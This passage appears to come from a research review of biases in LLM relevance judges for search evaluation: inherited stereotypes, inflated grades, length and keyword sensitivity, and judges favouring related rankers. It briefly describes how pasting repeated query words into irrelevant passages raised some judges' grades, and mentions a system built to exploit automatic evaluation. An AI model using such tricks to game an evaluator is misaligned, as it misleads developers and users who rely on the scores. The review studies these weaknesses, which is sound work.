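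Newer models are therefore still sensitive to irrelevant context, but the effect here runs opposite to threshold priming. A low earlier score lowered the next grade, whereas in threshold priming low-quality openings raised later grades. We can't use one result to predict the size of the other.

Developers still use batch judging, and some try to prevent priming with instructions in the prompt. A prompt in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) tells the model to score each document on a fixed scale, regardless of what else is in the batch. Such instructions may not be enough. Kapetanovic and colleagues tried telling a judge to disregard the earlier score and asking it to reason step by step, but neither reduced the overall shift in its grades.

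### Pretraining text

An LLM first learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection, a step called pretraining. Developers then usually tune it on example requests and answers, which is called instruction tuning. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tested which step matters more for cognitive biases. They tuned two open models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on their own instruction data and on each other's, three times each with different random seeds, and measured 32 biases. To measure anchoring, for example, they compared a model's answers to a neutral question with its answers after a prompt that mentioned an arbitrary number.

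The models' biases grouped more clearly by pretrained model than by instruction data, which suggests that pretraining influenced them more. The silhouette score, which is near 0 when groups overlap and 1 when they are perfectly separate, was 0.104 for grouping by pretrained model, 0.028 for grouping by instruction data and 0.014 for random groups. Even 0.104 is a loose grouping. Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral tuned by other developers showed the same pattern, so it is less likely to be specific to OLMo and T5.

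This is evidence that the biases come from the pretrained model, but it doesn't show that they come from people. OLMo and T5 differ in both design and pretraining text, and either could explain why their biases differ. To isolate the effect of the text, researchers would have to pretrain the same design on two collections that differ only in the human bias they contain. Itzhak and colleagues considered pretraining one model on different collections but rejected it as too expensive.

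Developers train reward models on human choices between answers so that the models can score new answers automatically. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models from Llama and Gemma, Google's open model family, with the same preference data and settings. They then used the reward models to score every word in the vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?". Llama's reward models ranked words about individual achievement higher than Gemma's did, and Gemma's ranked words about relationships higher. The pretrained models differed in the same way.

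The gap narrowed during training but remained after about 77,000 human choices. Roughly 100,000 choices closed it for Llama and Gemma, but not for models built on Alibaba's Qwen. Two search teams could therefore train judges on the same human labels and get different leanings because they started from different models. Neither experiment measured relevance grades, so the effect of such leanings on those grades is unknown.

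### Preference ratings

Human ratings can also introduce bias. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 examples from a popular preference dataset. When only one of two answers used a list, raters chose it 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. A model trained on such choices could learn to treat lists and jargon as signs of quality.

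To see whether models had done so, the researchers rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time (length, list structure, jargon, flattery or vagueness), changing as little else as possible. They gave the pairs to four reward models trained on that dataset, to three commercial LLM evaluators, and to people. Across the five features, the models disagreed with the human majority on about 39% of pairs. The presence of a feature correlated at +0.36 with a strong reward model's choices but at −0.12 with people's. The LLM evaluators chose the more flattering answer about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

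The judges matched their raters less closely than they would have by simply copying them, which suggests that training can turn a slight human leaning into a much stronger rule. Bharadwaj and colleagues then added training pairs in which the worse answer had the exaggerated feature. The average gap between how often models and people chose the exaggerated answers fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, although disagreement rose slightly for list structure and flattery.

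The intervention shows that preference data can control these biases, but it doesn't prove that the original ratings caused them, because the new pairs might also suppress a bias learned in pretraining. Retraining on the original data with the imbalance removed would be a more direct test. In search, a judge that overvalues lists or jargon will favour providers who write that way, which is a form of item unfairness. However, the experiment compared chatbot answers, and web pages differ from one another in many more ways.

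### Assessors' labels as training data and examples

Developers can also fine-tune a judge on relevance labels, which means continuing its training on documents that assessors have graded. If many assessors contribute labels, their personal leanings and random slips will largely cancel, leaving the merited grade *t* and the shared error *s*. A judge that minimises its squared error against those labels will move towards their average:

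$$f^*(d) = E[\ell_{ad} \mid d] = t_d + s_g$$

More labels bring the judge closer to this target, so it will repeat the shared error on any affected pages it can recognise. It may look better than a single assessor because its grades contain fewer random errors.

*Do Large Language Models Rank Fairly?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence on fine-tuning a ranker. The researchers asked Mistral-7B, a small open model, to compare pairs of equally relevant Wikipedia articles, and it put articles about men first more than twice as often as articles about women. They then fine-tuned it on about 140,000 pairs per dataset, with equal numbers of answers favouring each group, and its results moved closer to parity on queries it had not seen. This suggests that the model picks up the group balance of its training labels. However, the tuned model also gave fewer consistent answers when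 the researchers reversed the order of a pair. They count this inconsistency as a sign of fairness, but a model that always picked the first article would also treat both groups equally while ignoring relevance.

Examples in a prompt can influence a judge without any training. In *Towards Fair Rankings*, Mousavian, Aliannejadi and colleagues (2025) asked LLMs whether passages were biased towards men, biased towards women or neutral. On one dataset, adding one example of a neutral passage raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's agreement with human labels from a kappa of 0.22 to 0.57. Three examples, one for each label, gave only 0.28. Whoever picks and labels the examples therefore has considerable influence over the judge. These results don't show that an assessor's prejudice passes through the examples, which would require comparing examples from biased and unbiased assessors.

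*Strategic Demonstration Selection for Improved Fairness in LLM In-Context Learning* comes nearer to that comparison by varying the groups in the examples. Including more people from minority groups made predictions from tabular data fairer without reducing accuracy. In answer grading, *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) describes using a scored example as an anchor to make grades more consistent across questions. But the model itself scores the example, so any mistake in that score could affect several later grades in the same way.

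### Guidelines and the choice of a judge

The most direct way to give an LLM judge a human standard is to copy the grading instructions for human assessors into its prompt. The prompt in the priming experiment used TREC's four grades and reserved the highest for a passage entirely about the topic. A page that answers the question clearly but also gives other useful advice would get a lower grade, even if readers would be just as happy with it.

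*Criteria-Based LLM Relevance Judgments* (2025) warns that small changes in a prompt can produce drastically different grades. A guideline that works well for trained assessors may therefore cause unexpected new errors when given to a model, as well as passing on errors it already contains.

Bias can enter even when a judge has never seen the assessors' labels, because developers usually try several prompts or models and keep the one that agrees best with people. Suppose 40 of 100 documents are relevant, 20 from provider A and 20 from provider B, and the assessors' only mistakes are to reject eight of B's relevant documents. A judge that makes no mistakes will match the assessors on 92 documents. Another judge that rejects the same eight and makes six random mistakes elsewhere will match them on 94. Kappa is also higher for the second judge, at 0.86 compared with 0.83, if its random mistakes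 are split evenly between the two labels. A developer who relies on agreement will therefore choose the judge that makes 14 mistakes, including the eight against B, over the one that makes none.

The published evidence that human bias reaches LLM judges this way is indirect. *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026) summarises an influential study by Thomas and colleagues, which found that LLMs labelled documents about as well as TREC assessors and much better than crowd workers. Such results help persuade developers to adopt LLM judges, but they measure agreement with human labels. *Persona Conditioning as an Assessor-Sensitivity Probe for LLM-Based IR Evaluation* (2026) cites work by Carterette and Soboroff in which systematic assessor error changed how systems ranked even though agreement on labels stayed high.

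The choice also depends on which kind of agreement a developer measures. According to *TRUE* (2025), Arabzadeh and Clarke found that asking LLMs to compare two documents gave the closest match to human labels, while asking for a yes-or-no label or a grade gave a better match to the human ranking of systems. *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation* (2026) points to evidence that forcing people to choose a single label for an ambiguous document can distort the validation of LLM judges. When a query has two readings, choosing a judge by its agreement with human labels favors one that shares the assessor's reading.

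### Tests that change the group

If LLM judges pick up human stereotypes, their grades should change when a document or query signals a different social group but relevance stays the same. Most available tests examine rankers rather than judges.

Wang and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Mistral-7B and Llama2-13B on data from the TREC Fair Ranking contests of 2021 and 2022, in which the users are volunteer editors looking for Wikipedia articles to improve. The data had 57 queries for 2021 and 44 for 2022, with 200 articles per query. The researchers compared articles about women with articles about men, and non-European articles with European ones.

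In the listwise test, the models ordered all the articles, and the researchers divided the average exposure of women or non-Europeans by that of men or Europeans. When the prompt didn't specify the users' group, the ratios were between 0.93 and 1.03, close to parity. But the models saw only article titles, and on average about 12% to 14% of their top 20 articles were relevant. A random order would also give a ratio of about 1, so near-parity from models that rank this poorly is weak evidence of fairness.

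The researchers also changed the prompt to say that the editors were male or female, or European or non-European. With female editors, the exposure ratio for women's articles rose to between 1.22 and 1.49, and precision was higher than with male editors. The word "female" may have worked as a search term, so these differences may not be entirely due to user unfairness. The precision of MonoT5, an older neural ranker that read the full articles, rose from 0.19 with the neutral prompt to 0.52 with the female one, a much larger increase than any LLM's. Since the added word can change the apparent topic, the test doesn't fully hold relevance fixed.

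The pairwise test is more informative. The models compared one article from each group, either both relevant or both irrelevant, and saw each pair in both orders. The table gives the number of times the models ranked an article about women or non-Europeans first, divided by the number of times they ranked one about men or Europeans first.

| Model | Women/men 2022: relevant | Irrelevant | Non-European/European 2022: relevant | Irrelevant | Non-European/European 2021: relevant | Irrelevant |
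|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.02 | 1.66 | 0.96 | 0.75 | 1.49 | 1.10 |
| GPT-4 | 1.10 | 1.44 | 1.23 | 0.87 | 1.45 | 1.07 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.42 | 0.87 | 1.68 | 1.03 | 1.60 | 0.65 |
| Llama2-13B | 1.87 | 3.16 | 1.51 | 0.67 | 1.80 | 0.69 |

Many of these ratios are far from 1, and among relevant pairs, ten of the twelve favour women or non-Europeans. If the models had just absorbed a preference for men and Europeans from their training text, most ratios should have gone the other way. Safety tuning might have overcorrected such a preference, but the experiment didn't test this.

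Each pair also contained two different articles with the same relevance label, so one could still have matched the query better. That can't easily explain why Mistral and Llama 2 leaned in opposite directions on gender, since they judged articles from the same dataset. At least one of them probably responded to something other than relevance. But the results come from a single run, and the order of the articles often affected the answer more than the group did. In the gender pairs labelled relevant, GPT-4 put women first 25% of the time and men first 23%. In the remaining half, its answer apparently changed with the order.

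Résumé experiments control content more carefully because researchers can change the group signal without changing the qualifications. *Small Changes, Large Consequences* found that retrieval models' rankings of synthetic résumés were highly sensitive to changes in both race and gender signals. Manhattan Institute's *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* found that gender cues, ethnicity cues and candidate order could influence which of two candidates an LLM chose. *A Study of Implicit Ranking Unfairness in Large Language Models* (2023) examines whether a user's name alone, with no stated gender, can change an LLM's ranking.

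These results are a reason to test LLM judges for the same biases, but they don't measure how large those biases would be. A ranker must put one document above another, so a tiny preference can decide every close pair, whereas a judge can give both documents the same grade. Suppose a model slightly favours one group and so scores two equally good pages 2.1 and 2.3. A ranker will always put the second page first, but a judge that rounds to whole grades will give both a 2. If the scores are 2.4 and 2.6, the same bias produces a difference of a full grade. A ranker test can also miss a bias that matters in judging. If a model underrates all pages about a region equally, and every candidate for a query is about that region, their order won't change but their grades will be too low.

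Language is harder to isolate because translation can change a document's clarity as well as its language. *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* reports that LLM and human labels on Brazilian Portuguese collections ranked systems similarly under nDCG@10 but not under precision@10. Without matched English documents, the result can't show whether the judge treats Portuguese pages worse than English ones. A controlled test would give the judge the same query and passage in two languages, or in a standard and a regional dialect, after speakers of both had confirmed that the versions were equally useful.

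### LLMs that label gender bias

Evaluators also use LLMs to detect bias in search results. The usual automatic method counts words such as "he" and "she", which can mislead when a passage mentions several people. Mousavian and colleagues tested whether LLMs do better. They used Grep-BiasIR, the dataset of gendered document versions from the human experiments, and MSMGenderBias, a new collection of 893 passages from ordinary search results. People labelled 636 of these passages neutral, 144 biased towards men and 113 biased towards women.

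The paper's abstract gives figures of 58.77% for Grep-BiasIR and 18.51% for MSMGenderBias, which are easy to mistake for kappas of about 0.59 and 0.19. They are in fact gains in kappa over a word-counting method called NFaiRR:

| Dataset | Best LLM | NFaiRR | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grep-BiasIR | 0.858 (GPT-4o) | 0.270 | 0.588 |
| MSMGenderBias | 0.572 (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct) | 0.387 | 0.185 |

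The gains depend heavily on choosing the best combination of model and prompt after seeing the results. Only four of the 16 combinations beat NFaiRR, the word counter, on MSMGenderBias, and GPT-4o without examples scored below it, at 0.33. The comparison is also uneven, because NFaiRR separates only neutral from non-neutral passages, while the LLMs also had to name the gender. Accuracy is a poor guide because labelling every passage neutral would be 71% accurate, and the best LLM reached 82%.

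Agreement on Grep-BiasIR is high partly because its creators labelled documents by identifying gendered words. A model can therefore do well by working out which gender a text mentions, without understanding stereotypes. For MSMGenderBias, the researchers designed the crowd workers' instructions to match the LLM prompt, so both may have applied the same debatable definition of bias. One passage concerns a nine-year-old patient whose mother struggles to manage his hair. The paper treats "male" as the correct label because the patient is a boy, but a medical report about one boy isn't necessarily biased. Even with the matched instructions, the crowd workers agreed only moderately, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two labellers) of 0.575.

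The LLMs' accuracy also differed with the gender being stereotyped. On Grep-BiasIR, Mixtral, another open model, correctly labelled 76% of the 54 documents with male stereotypes but 63% of the 120 with female ones, while GPT-4o did slightly better on the female ones. These samples are so small that even Mixtral's gap could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.08).

If such gaps are real, they can distort a fairness audit. Mousavian and colleagues' own fairness measure rewards exposure for neutral documents and penalises a gap between the genders:

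$$\mathrm{CWEx} = \alpha E_{\text{neutral}} - (1-\alpha)\,|E_{\text{male}} - E_{\text{female}}|$$

Each *E* is a group's share of the available exposure, and α sets how much neutral documents count. Suppose α is 0.5 and a result list gives 60% of exposure to neutral documents, 30% to male-biased ones and 10% to female-biased ones. Its score is 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20. If the LLM mislabels a third of the male-biased exposure as neutral, the score becomes 0.35 − 0.05 = 0.30. A correctly labelled list with 60% neutral, 20% male-biased and 20% female-biased exposure would also score 0.30, so the audit would rate the two lists as equally fair.

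## Errors that LLM judges add: inflated scores and a preference for LLM rankers

An LLM judge can treat every social group alike and still evaluate a search system wrongly. Many LLM judges give higher grades than human assessors do. This alone might not change which system scores best, but their grades also change with a passage's length and wording, which favours some pages over others. LLM judges can also misjudge the same passages that LLM rankers misjudge, and these shared errors favour those rankers.

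### One automatic judgement

Microsoft described how it labels Bing results with LLMs but didn't release reusable software, so Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues (2024), in *UMBRELA*, built an open-source version. Their program sends GPT-4o a query, a passage and TREC's four grades, described in almost the same words NIST gave its assessors. The prompt tells the model to consider what the searcher probably wanted, measure how well the passage matches that intent and how trustworthy it is, and then choose a grade from 0 to 3. The model returns only the number. NIST's scale doesn't mention trustworthiness, so the LLM judge and the assessors apply slightly different standards.

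For the 2019 contest query "what is the daily life of thai people", the assessor gave a 3 to a passage explaining the colours of the Thai flag, while UMBRELA gave it a 0. Upadhyay and colleagues agree with UMBRELA, and the assessor's grade is hard to explain.

A single disagreement like this can decide which system scores higher on a query. Suppose both evaluators grade the only other relevant passage 2. System A returns the flag passage first and the other passage second, and system B returns them in the opposite order. With the assessor's labels, A has an nDCG of 1 and B has 0.91. With UMBRELA's labels, the flag passage adds nothing to the score, so A falls to 0.63 and B rises to 1.

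Over the five contests from 2019 to 2023, UMBRELA's agreement with the assessors on the four grades had a kappa of 0.31 to 0.37. UMBRELA matched about 75% of the assessors' 0s, 50% of their 1s, 30% of their 2s and 45% of their 3s. The system rankings were much closer, with taus from 0.87 to 0.94. On the 2019 passages, UMBRELA agreed with the original assessors more than the academics who re-judged the passages did, but the academics had a harder sample, with fewer clearly irrelevant passages. Researchers now often start from UMBRELA's prompt, and *Does UMBRELA Work on Other LLMs?* (2025) reuses it unchanged with other large and small models.

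### Inflated grades

In early studies, LLM judges were sometimes stricter than human assessors. In *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023), GPT-3.5 agreed with TREC assessors on 90% of the documents they had called irrelevant, but on only 50% of those they had called relevant. In Microsoft's *Large language models can accurately predict searcher preferences* (2023), the model labeled 44% of documents "not relevant" with one prompt, while assessors labeled 33% that way. Later work mostly found the opposite. *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) found that human assessors were stricter than UMBRELA, though it argues that UMBRELA's labels can replace manual ones for comparing whole runs.

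*When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the inflation in four small open models, using variants of the UMBRELA prompt on the 2019 and 2020 passages. The table compares the models' grades with the assessors'. The excess is the model's average grade minus the assessors' average.

| Model | 2019: too high | Too low | Excess | 2020: too high | Too low | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
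| Gemma-3-4B | 62% | 8% | 0.74 | 67% | 5% | 0.90 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 50% | 12% | 0.56 | 51% | 8% | 0.69 |
| Mistral-7B | 54% | 10% | 0.56 | 55% | 7% | 0.65 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 47% | 10% | 0.46 | 45% | 7% | 0.52 |

Most of the errors were mild, such as rating an irrelevant passage 1 or 2. When the models could choose only relevant or irrelevant, the share of passages overrated fell to 19% to 23% for three of them, but Gemma still overrated 38% in 2019 and 45% in 2020.

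Part of this imbalance arises because 56% of the labelled 2019 passages are irrelevant, and a judge cannot grade an irrelevant passage too low. Even careless grading therefore raises the average. A judge that picked among the four grades at random would grade 55% of all the labelled passages too high and 20% too low, with an average excess of 0.71. Gemma's excess is about the same, so its apparent leniency may be partly an inability to recognise irrelevant passages.

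Asking a model to compare two passages avoids inflated grades because the model doesn't grade either one. Yu and colleagues asked models which passage in a pair was more relevant, and showed each pair in both orders. The answer changed with the order for about 30% to 45% of pairs. (The paper prints 24% for Llama in 2020, but that row adds up to only 94%.) The models seldom chose the worse passage both times, doing so for 4% to 10% of pairs. But even when one passage had the highest grade for its query and the other was irrelevant, nearly a third of pairs had no consistent winner.

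Developers can't rely on the models' confidence to find these errors. On the 2019 passages that Gemma labelled relevant, it gave that label an average probability of 0.987 when it was correct and 0.989 when it was wrong.

### Length and query words

A judge that overrated all pages equally would put no provider at a disadvantage, so Yu and colleagues tested whether features other than relevance change the grade. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash summarise and expand passages, and kept only the versions that the same model judged to have the original meaning. All four judges tended to give the summaries lower grades. Expanding a passage often raised a low grade but sometimes lowered a high one. This could happen without any preference for length, because the lowest grade, 0, can only rise and the highest, 3, can only fall. The lower grades for summaries are stronger evidence, although a summary can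 keep the general meaning and still lose the detail that answered the query. If the effect is real, a site that answers questions briefly will score worse than one that gives the same answer at length.

Another test added one sentence to the start of passages that both the assessors and the model had graded irrelevant. For the query "do goldfish grow", one version of the sentence answered the question in different words, saying that orange cyprinids keep getting bigger. Another version mentioned "goldfish" and "grow" only as examples of words, and another just repeated the query.

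Passages with the added answer mostly got a 1 or a 2. Yu and colleagues count the lack of 3s as a failure to recognise meaning, but on TREC's scale a 2 is the right grade for an answer surrounded by irrelevant text. Repeating the query in irrelevant passages caused more serious errors. Gemma gave most of these passages a 3, while Mistral and Qwen were fairly resistant. Mentioning the query's words as examples also raised some models' grades, though Qwen's mostly stayed at 0.

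Page owners could exploit this weakness by pasting likely queries into their pages. The weakness may also favour traditional keyword systems, which tend to return passages containing the query's words. But the four models have only 3 to 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may be less susceptible.

### When inflation changes the order of systems

Larger and newer models inflate grades too. Fernandes, Castro and colleagues (2026), in *NORMASTCU*, asked four auditors at Brazil's Federal Court of Accounts to grade 812 pairs of queries and legal documents from 0 to 2. They then had DeepSeek-V3.2, gpt-5-mini and Sabiazinho-4, a Brazilian model, grade the same pairs, using one prompt for a grade alone and another for a short reason followed by a grade. On average, DeepSeek's grades were 0.08 to 0.18 points higher than the auditors', gpt-5-mini's 0.45 to 0.47 and Sabiazinho's 0.47 to 0.52. The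 auditors unanimously graded 360 pairs irrelevant, but gpt-5-mini graded only about half of those irrelevant. *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* tested Jev, a model released in September 2026 that returns structured decisions instead of text, on the same 812 pairs. Jev graded 283 of them too high and 84 too low.

Fernandes and colleagues then ranked 15 search systems with each set of labels. Besides precision and nDCG, they used recall, the share of all known relevant documents that appear in the top ten, and mean reciprocal rank (MRR), the average across queries of one divided by the rank of the first relevant document. The table gives the range of tau across the six combinations of model and prompt, and the range of the systems' scores with the auditors' labels.

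| Measure | Tau with the auditors' ranking | Systems' scores |
|---|---|---|
| Precision@10 | 0.79–0.87 | 0.137–0.191 |
| Recall@10 | 0.77–0.85 | 0.268–0.399 |
| nDCG@10 | 0.81–0.92 | 0.242–0.388 |
| MRR | 0.83–0.94 | 0.356–0.550 |

Inflated scores may be one reason for the weaker results under precision and recall. When partly relevant documents count as relevant, the auditors' labels give about 6.5 relevant documents per query, while gpt-5-mini's give about 13. If the judge wrongly raises a document from 0 to 1, precision counts it the same as a document scored 2, but nDCG gives it only half the gain.

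That can't be the whole explanation, because MRR also ignores the difference between a 1 and a 2, yet gpt-5-mini's MRR ranking had a tau of 0.94. DeepSeek, the least generous judge, reached only 0.83 to 0.85. The low taus for precision may be due more to the systems being nearly tied. The best and worst systems differ by only about half a relevant document per query, so a few changed labels can reorder them.

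Fernandes and colleagues recommend nDCG or MRR for comparing systems with LLM labels. That seems sensible for this collection, but with only 46 queries, most of the confidence intervals for tau include values below 0.9, the level at which Voorhees treats two rankings as equivalent. Eight of the 15 systems are variants of BM25 and the rest compare numerical representations of queries and documents, so the experiment doesn't show how these judges would treat LLMs that reorder results by reading them.

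Developers usually need to choose between systems that are all fairly good. *Limitations of Automatic Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Otero, Parapar and Barreiro, 2024) tested whether LLM labels preserve the differences that human labels show among the best systems, and whether they lead to the same conclusions about statistical significance. The LLM labels ranked the best systems unfairly and very often showed significant differences that the human labels did not, so a team that trusted them could replace its ranker with one that is no better.

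### LLM rankers against rankings made from human labels

The best systems increasingly use LLMs themselves. To test whether LLM judges favour such systems, Balog and colleagues had seven LLM rankers reorder the top 100 BM25 results for each query in the 2019 and 2020 passage contests. One was RankT5, a model fine-tuned for ranking. Two others sorted the passages by a model's probability of responding "Yes" when asked whether each one answered the query. The remaining four used a pairwise method, which has a model choose between two passages at a time and counts each passage's wins.

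Balog and colleagues also made six artificial rankings from the assessors' labels. They made the "perfect" one by sorting the 100 results by human grade, and the others by swapping some of its top passages with some from the bottom. Four Gemini models then judged all the rankings using UMBRELA's prompt. The smallest model agreed with the assessors no more often than expected by chance, so Balog and colleagues excluded its results. The table shows nDCG@10 for some of the rankings, calculated with human labels and with labels from Gemini 1.5 Pro.

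| Ranking | 2019: human | 2019: Gemini | 2020: human | 2020: Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.506 | 0.712 | 0.483 | 0.719 |
| Yes/no method, FLAN-T5-XXL | 0.673 | 0.881 | 0.639 | 0.878 |
| RankT5 | 0.731 | 0.916 | 0.696 | 0.899 |
| Pairwise method, FLAN-UL2 | 0.734 | 0.928 | 0.718 | 0.917 |
| Pairwise method, Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.747 | 0.947 | 0.699 | 0.933 |
| Perfect human-label ranking | 0.892 | 0.864 | 0.871 | 0.824 |
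| Perfect, with top two and bottom two swapped | 0.713 | 0.783 | 0.672 | 0.746 |

The perfect ranking was far ahead with human labels, but all seven LLM rankers beat it in both years when Gemini 1.5 Pro supplied the labels. Tau between the human and Gemini orders of all 14 rankings was only 0.08 in 2019 and 0.14 in 2020, compared with 0.60 and 0.87 for the six human-label rankings alone. Upadhyay and colleagues found taus of 0.89 and 0.94 for the same years with GPT-4o and the actual contest runs, so a judge that does well on one set of systems may do badly on another.

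### How much of the reversal is favouritism?

Balog and colleagues conclude that LLM judges are strongly biased towards LLM rankers. The judge's prompt contains only a query and a passage, and nothing in it identifies the ranker that returned the passage. The judge can therefore favour a ranker only by overrating the passages that ranker puts near the top, which will happen if the judge and the ranker make the same mistakes.

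The reversal could also come from the human labels. The perfect ranking is perfect only according to one assessor per query, so it reflects that person's mistakes and interpretation of the query. Any other evaluator, human or machine, will probably give it a lower score.

A simple model separates these explanations. Let *t* be the grade a passage merits. The assessor's grade is *t* plus an error *h*, the ranker's score is *t* plus an error *f*, and the judge's grade is *t* plus an error *m*. Suppose that *h* is unrelated to the models' errors, but that *f* and *m* have a covariance of *C*, which is positive if the ranker and the judge tend to make the same mistakes. A ranking tends to do better under a judge when its scores correlate more closely with the judge's grades. Writing *V* for a variance, the ratio of the two correlations is:

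$$\frac{\rho(\text{ranker},\ \text{judge})}{\rho(\text{assessor},\ \text{judge})} = \left(1+\frac{C}{V_t}\right)\sqrt{\frac{V_t+V_h}{V_t+V_f}}$$

When the ratio is above 1, the judge tends to put the LLM ranker above the perfect ranking. Shared errors can cause this, but so can a ranker that is less noisy than one assessor. For example, the ratio is 1.15 without any favouritism if merit and the assessor's error each have a variance of 1, the ranker's error has a variance of 0.5, and *C* is zero.

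Parry and colleagues had new human assessors re-judge the 2019 passages, then used the original labels to score the rankings made from the new grades. These rankings scored between 0.76 and 0.81, depending on how the researchers combined the grades, which is about level with the best LLM rankers. Rankings made from human labels can therefore lose their lead over LLM rankers when a different person judges them, even without an LLM judge.

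This suggests that an impartial judge would score the perfect ranking and the best LLM rankers about equally. In the 2019 data, the perfect ranking led the best LLM ranker by 0.145 with human labels and trailed it by 0.083 with Gemini's, a swing of 0.228. Losing the 0.145 lead accounts for about 64% of this swing and could happen with any independent evaluator. Shared errors might explain the other 36%.

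This split is only a rough estimate, because Parry and colleagues tested stronger rankers on different candidate passages, and equal differences in nDCG may not mean the same thing near the top of the scale. Some shared error still seems likely. The yes/no method with FLAN-T5-XXL scored only 0.673 with human labels, so it was probably noisier than a second assessor, yet Gemini placed it above the perfect ranking.

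BM25 doesn't use an LLM, yet its score on the 2019 data rose by 0.206 when Gemini's labels replaced the human ones, while the LLM rankers' scores rose by an average of 0.199. This doesn't fit Balog and colleagues' conclusion that the judges severely underestimate systems without LLMs. However, BM25 started lower and had more room to improve. Its gain was 42% of the maximum possible, compared with about 70% for the LLM rankers. A fairer test would use a ranker without an LLM that scored as well as the LLM rankers on the human labels, but the experiment didn't include one.

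Comparing two LLM rankers avoids the problem with human-label rankings. FLAN-UL2 and Gemini 1.5 Flash used the same pairwise method, and human labels showed no significant difference between them in either year. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored Gemini 1.5 Flash significantly higher than FLAN-UL2 in both years, even though Flash's score from human labels was slightly lower in 2020. This may be favouritism towards a related model. Flash could also be the better ranker, with the human labels too noisy to show it because only one assessor labelled each of the 54 queries.

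There is also evidence of shared errors from outside this experiment. *Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM Relevance Judgment Bias Analysis* (2026) summarises research in which LLM judges often agreed with each other more than with people. In Fernandes and colleagues' data, kappa was 0.63 to 0.91 between LLM judges, 0.55 to 0.73 between auditors, and 0.32 to 0.53 between an LLM judge and an auditor. These kappas give partial credit for near misses, and the highest one compares two prompts for the same model. The LLM judges agreed with the auditors less than the auditors agreed with each other, which would not happen if the LLM judges were just less noisy than people. The LLM judges, the auditors or both must therefore share errors within their own group. Inflation is one such error, since all six LLM judges graded too high on average.

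### Re-rankers as judges

Circularity means using the same or similar models both to produce results and to judge them. Meng, Mo and colleagues (2026) studied an extreme case in *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges*, where re-rankers, models that reorder the results of a faster search, also judged the reordered lists. They used eight re-rankers from the monoT5, RankLLaMA and Rank1 families; Rank1 writes out its reasoning before it answers. To turn a re-ranker into a judge, they either used its "true" or "false" answer as the label or counted every passage above a cut-off score as relevant.

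These judges were reasonably good, doing at least as well as UMBRELA in about 40% to 50% of comparisons with human labels and system rankings. But each tended to score its own ranking highest, followed by rankings from its own model family. For example, the RankLLaMA-7B judge put RankLLaMA-7B first and RankLLaMA-13B second, while the 13B judge did the reverse.

This design almost guarantees that a model will favor its own ranking. If it ranks passages by score and then counts those above a cut-off as relevant, all the passages it labels relevant will be at the top of its own list. A preference for rankings by other models in its family is more informative. Those are separate models with different scores, so the family must agree on many passages that other families judge differently.

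The judges didn't favour all LLM rankers equally. The monoT5 and RankLLaMA judges rated each other's families second and Rank1 much lower, sometimes close to BM25. Rank1 also scored below those families with human labels, but those scores for Rank1 are probably too low. Unlabelled passages count as irrelevant, and in 2021 only 76% of Rank1-7B's top ten results had a human label, compared with 97% for RankLLaMA-7B. We therefore can't tell how much the monoT5 and RankLLaMA judges underrated Rank1. They also tended to overestimate BM25, which isn't an LLM ranker, whereas UMBRELA and the Rank1 judges scored it accurately.

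Circularity also limits how much progress an evaluation can detect. Soboroff (2025), in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*, argues that an LLM that writes the labels sets a ceiling on performance. A ranker that reproduces the judge's labels gets a perfect score, while a better ranker loses marks whenever it finds good passages that the judge missed. A human assessor's labels also set a ceiling, but developers can run a publicly available LLM judge inside their ranker, which they can't do with a human assessor. Balog and colleagues describe a demonstration by Clarke and Dietz in the 2024 TREC contest, where a system built to exploit the automatic evaluation came 5th under it but 28th when people judged the results.

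Jev's results as a re-ranker show how hard it can be to recognise circularity in ordinary experiments. Jev raised BM25's nDCG@10 from 0.333 to 0.633 on a collection labelled by an LLM, but only from 0.356 to 0.403 on the auditors' collection. The larger gain may come from an LLM's labels favouring a model that judges relevance in a similar way, or from other differences between the two experiments. In the first, Jev reordered 1,000 short web passages per query, while in the second it reordered 100 long legal documents.

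### Text written by LLMs

An LLM judge might also favour pages that an LLM wrote, whichever system found them. This would be unfair to providers who write their own text. Balog and colleagues cite earlier studies in which LLMs preferred text generated by the same model. They also cite a study by Dai and others in which neural search models favoured LLM-generated passages.

Their own experiment found no such preference. They had Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrite the passages in 4,000 query-passage pairs, split evenly across the four human grades. Gemini 1.5 Pro then graded both versions and gave slightly more low grades to the rewritten passages than to the originals, even though both models are from the same family. RankT5's scores also barely changed, and the few differences were evenly split between increases and decreases.

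Balog and colleagues also replaced the passages in the perfect human-label ranking with rewritten versions. With Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge, nDCG@10 was 0.868 for the rewritten text and 0.883 for the original in 2019, and 0.825 and 0.818 in 2020. Neither difference is significant, but this test could easily miss a preference for the rewritten text. If the judge raised the grades of all the rewritten passages by a similar proportion, the ideal list would improve along with the actual one, and nDCG would hardly change. The scores for the original text also differ from those in the main experiment (0.864 and 0.824) by about as much as they differ from the scores for the rewritten text.

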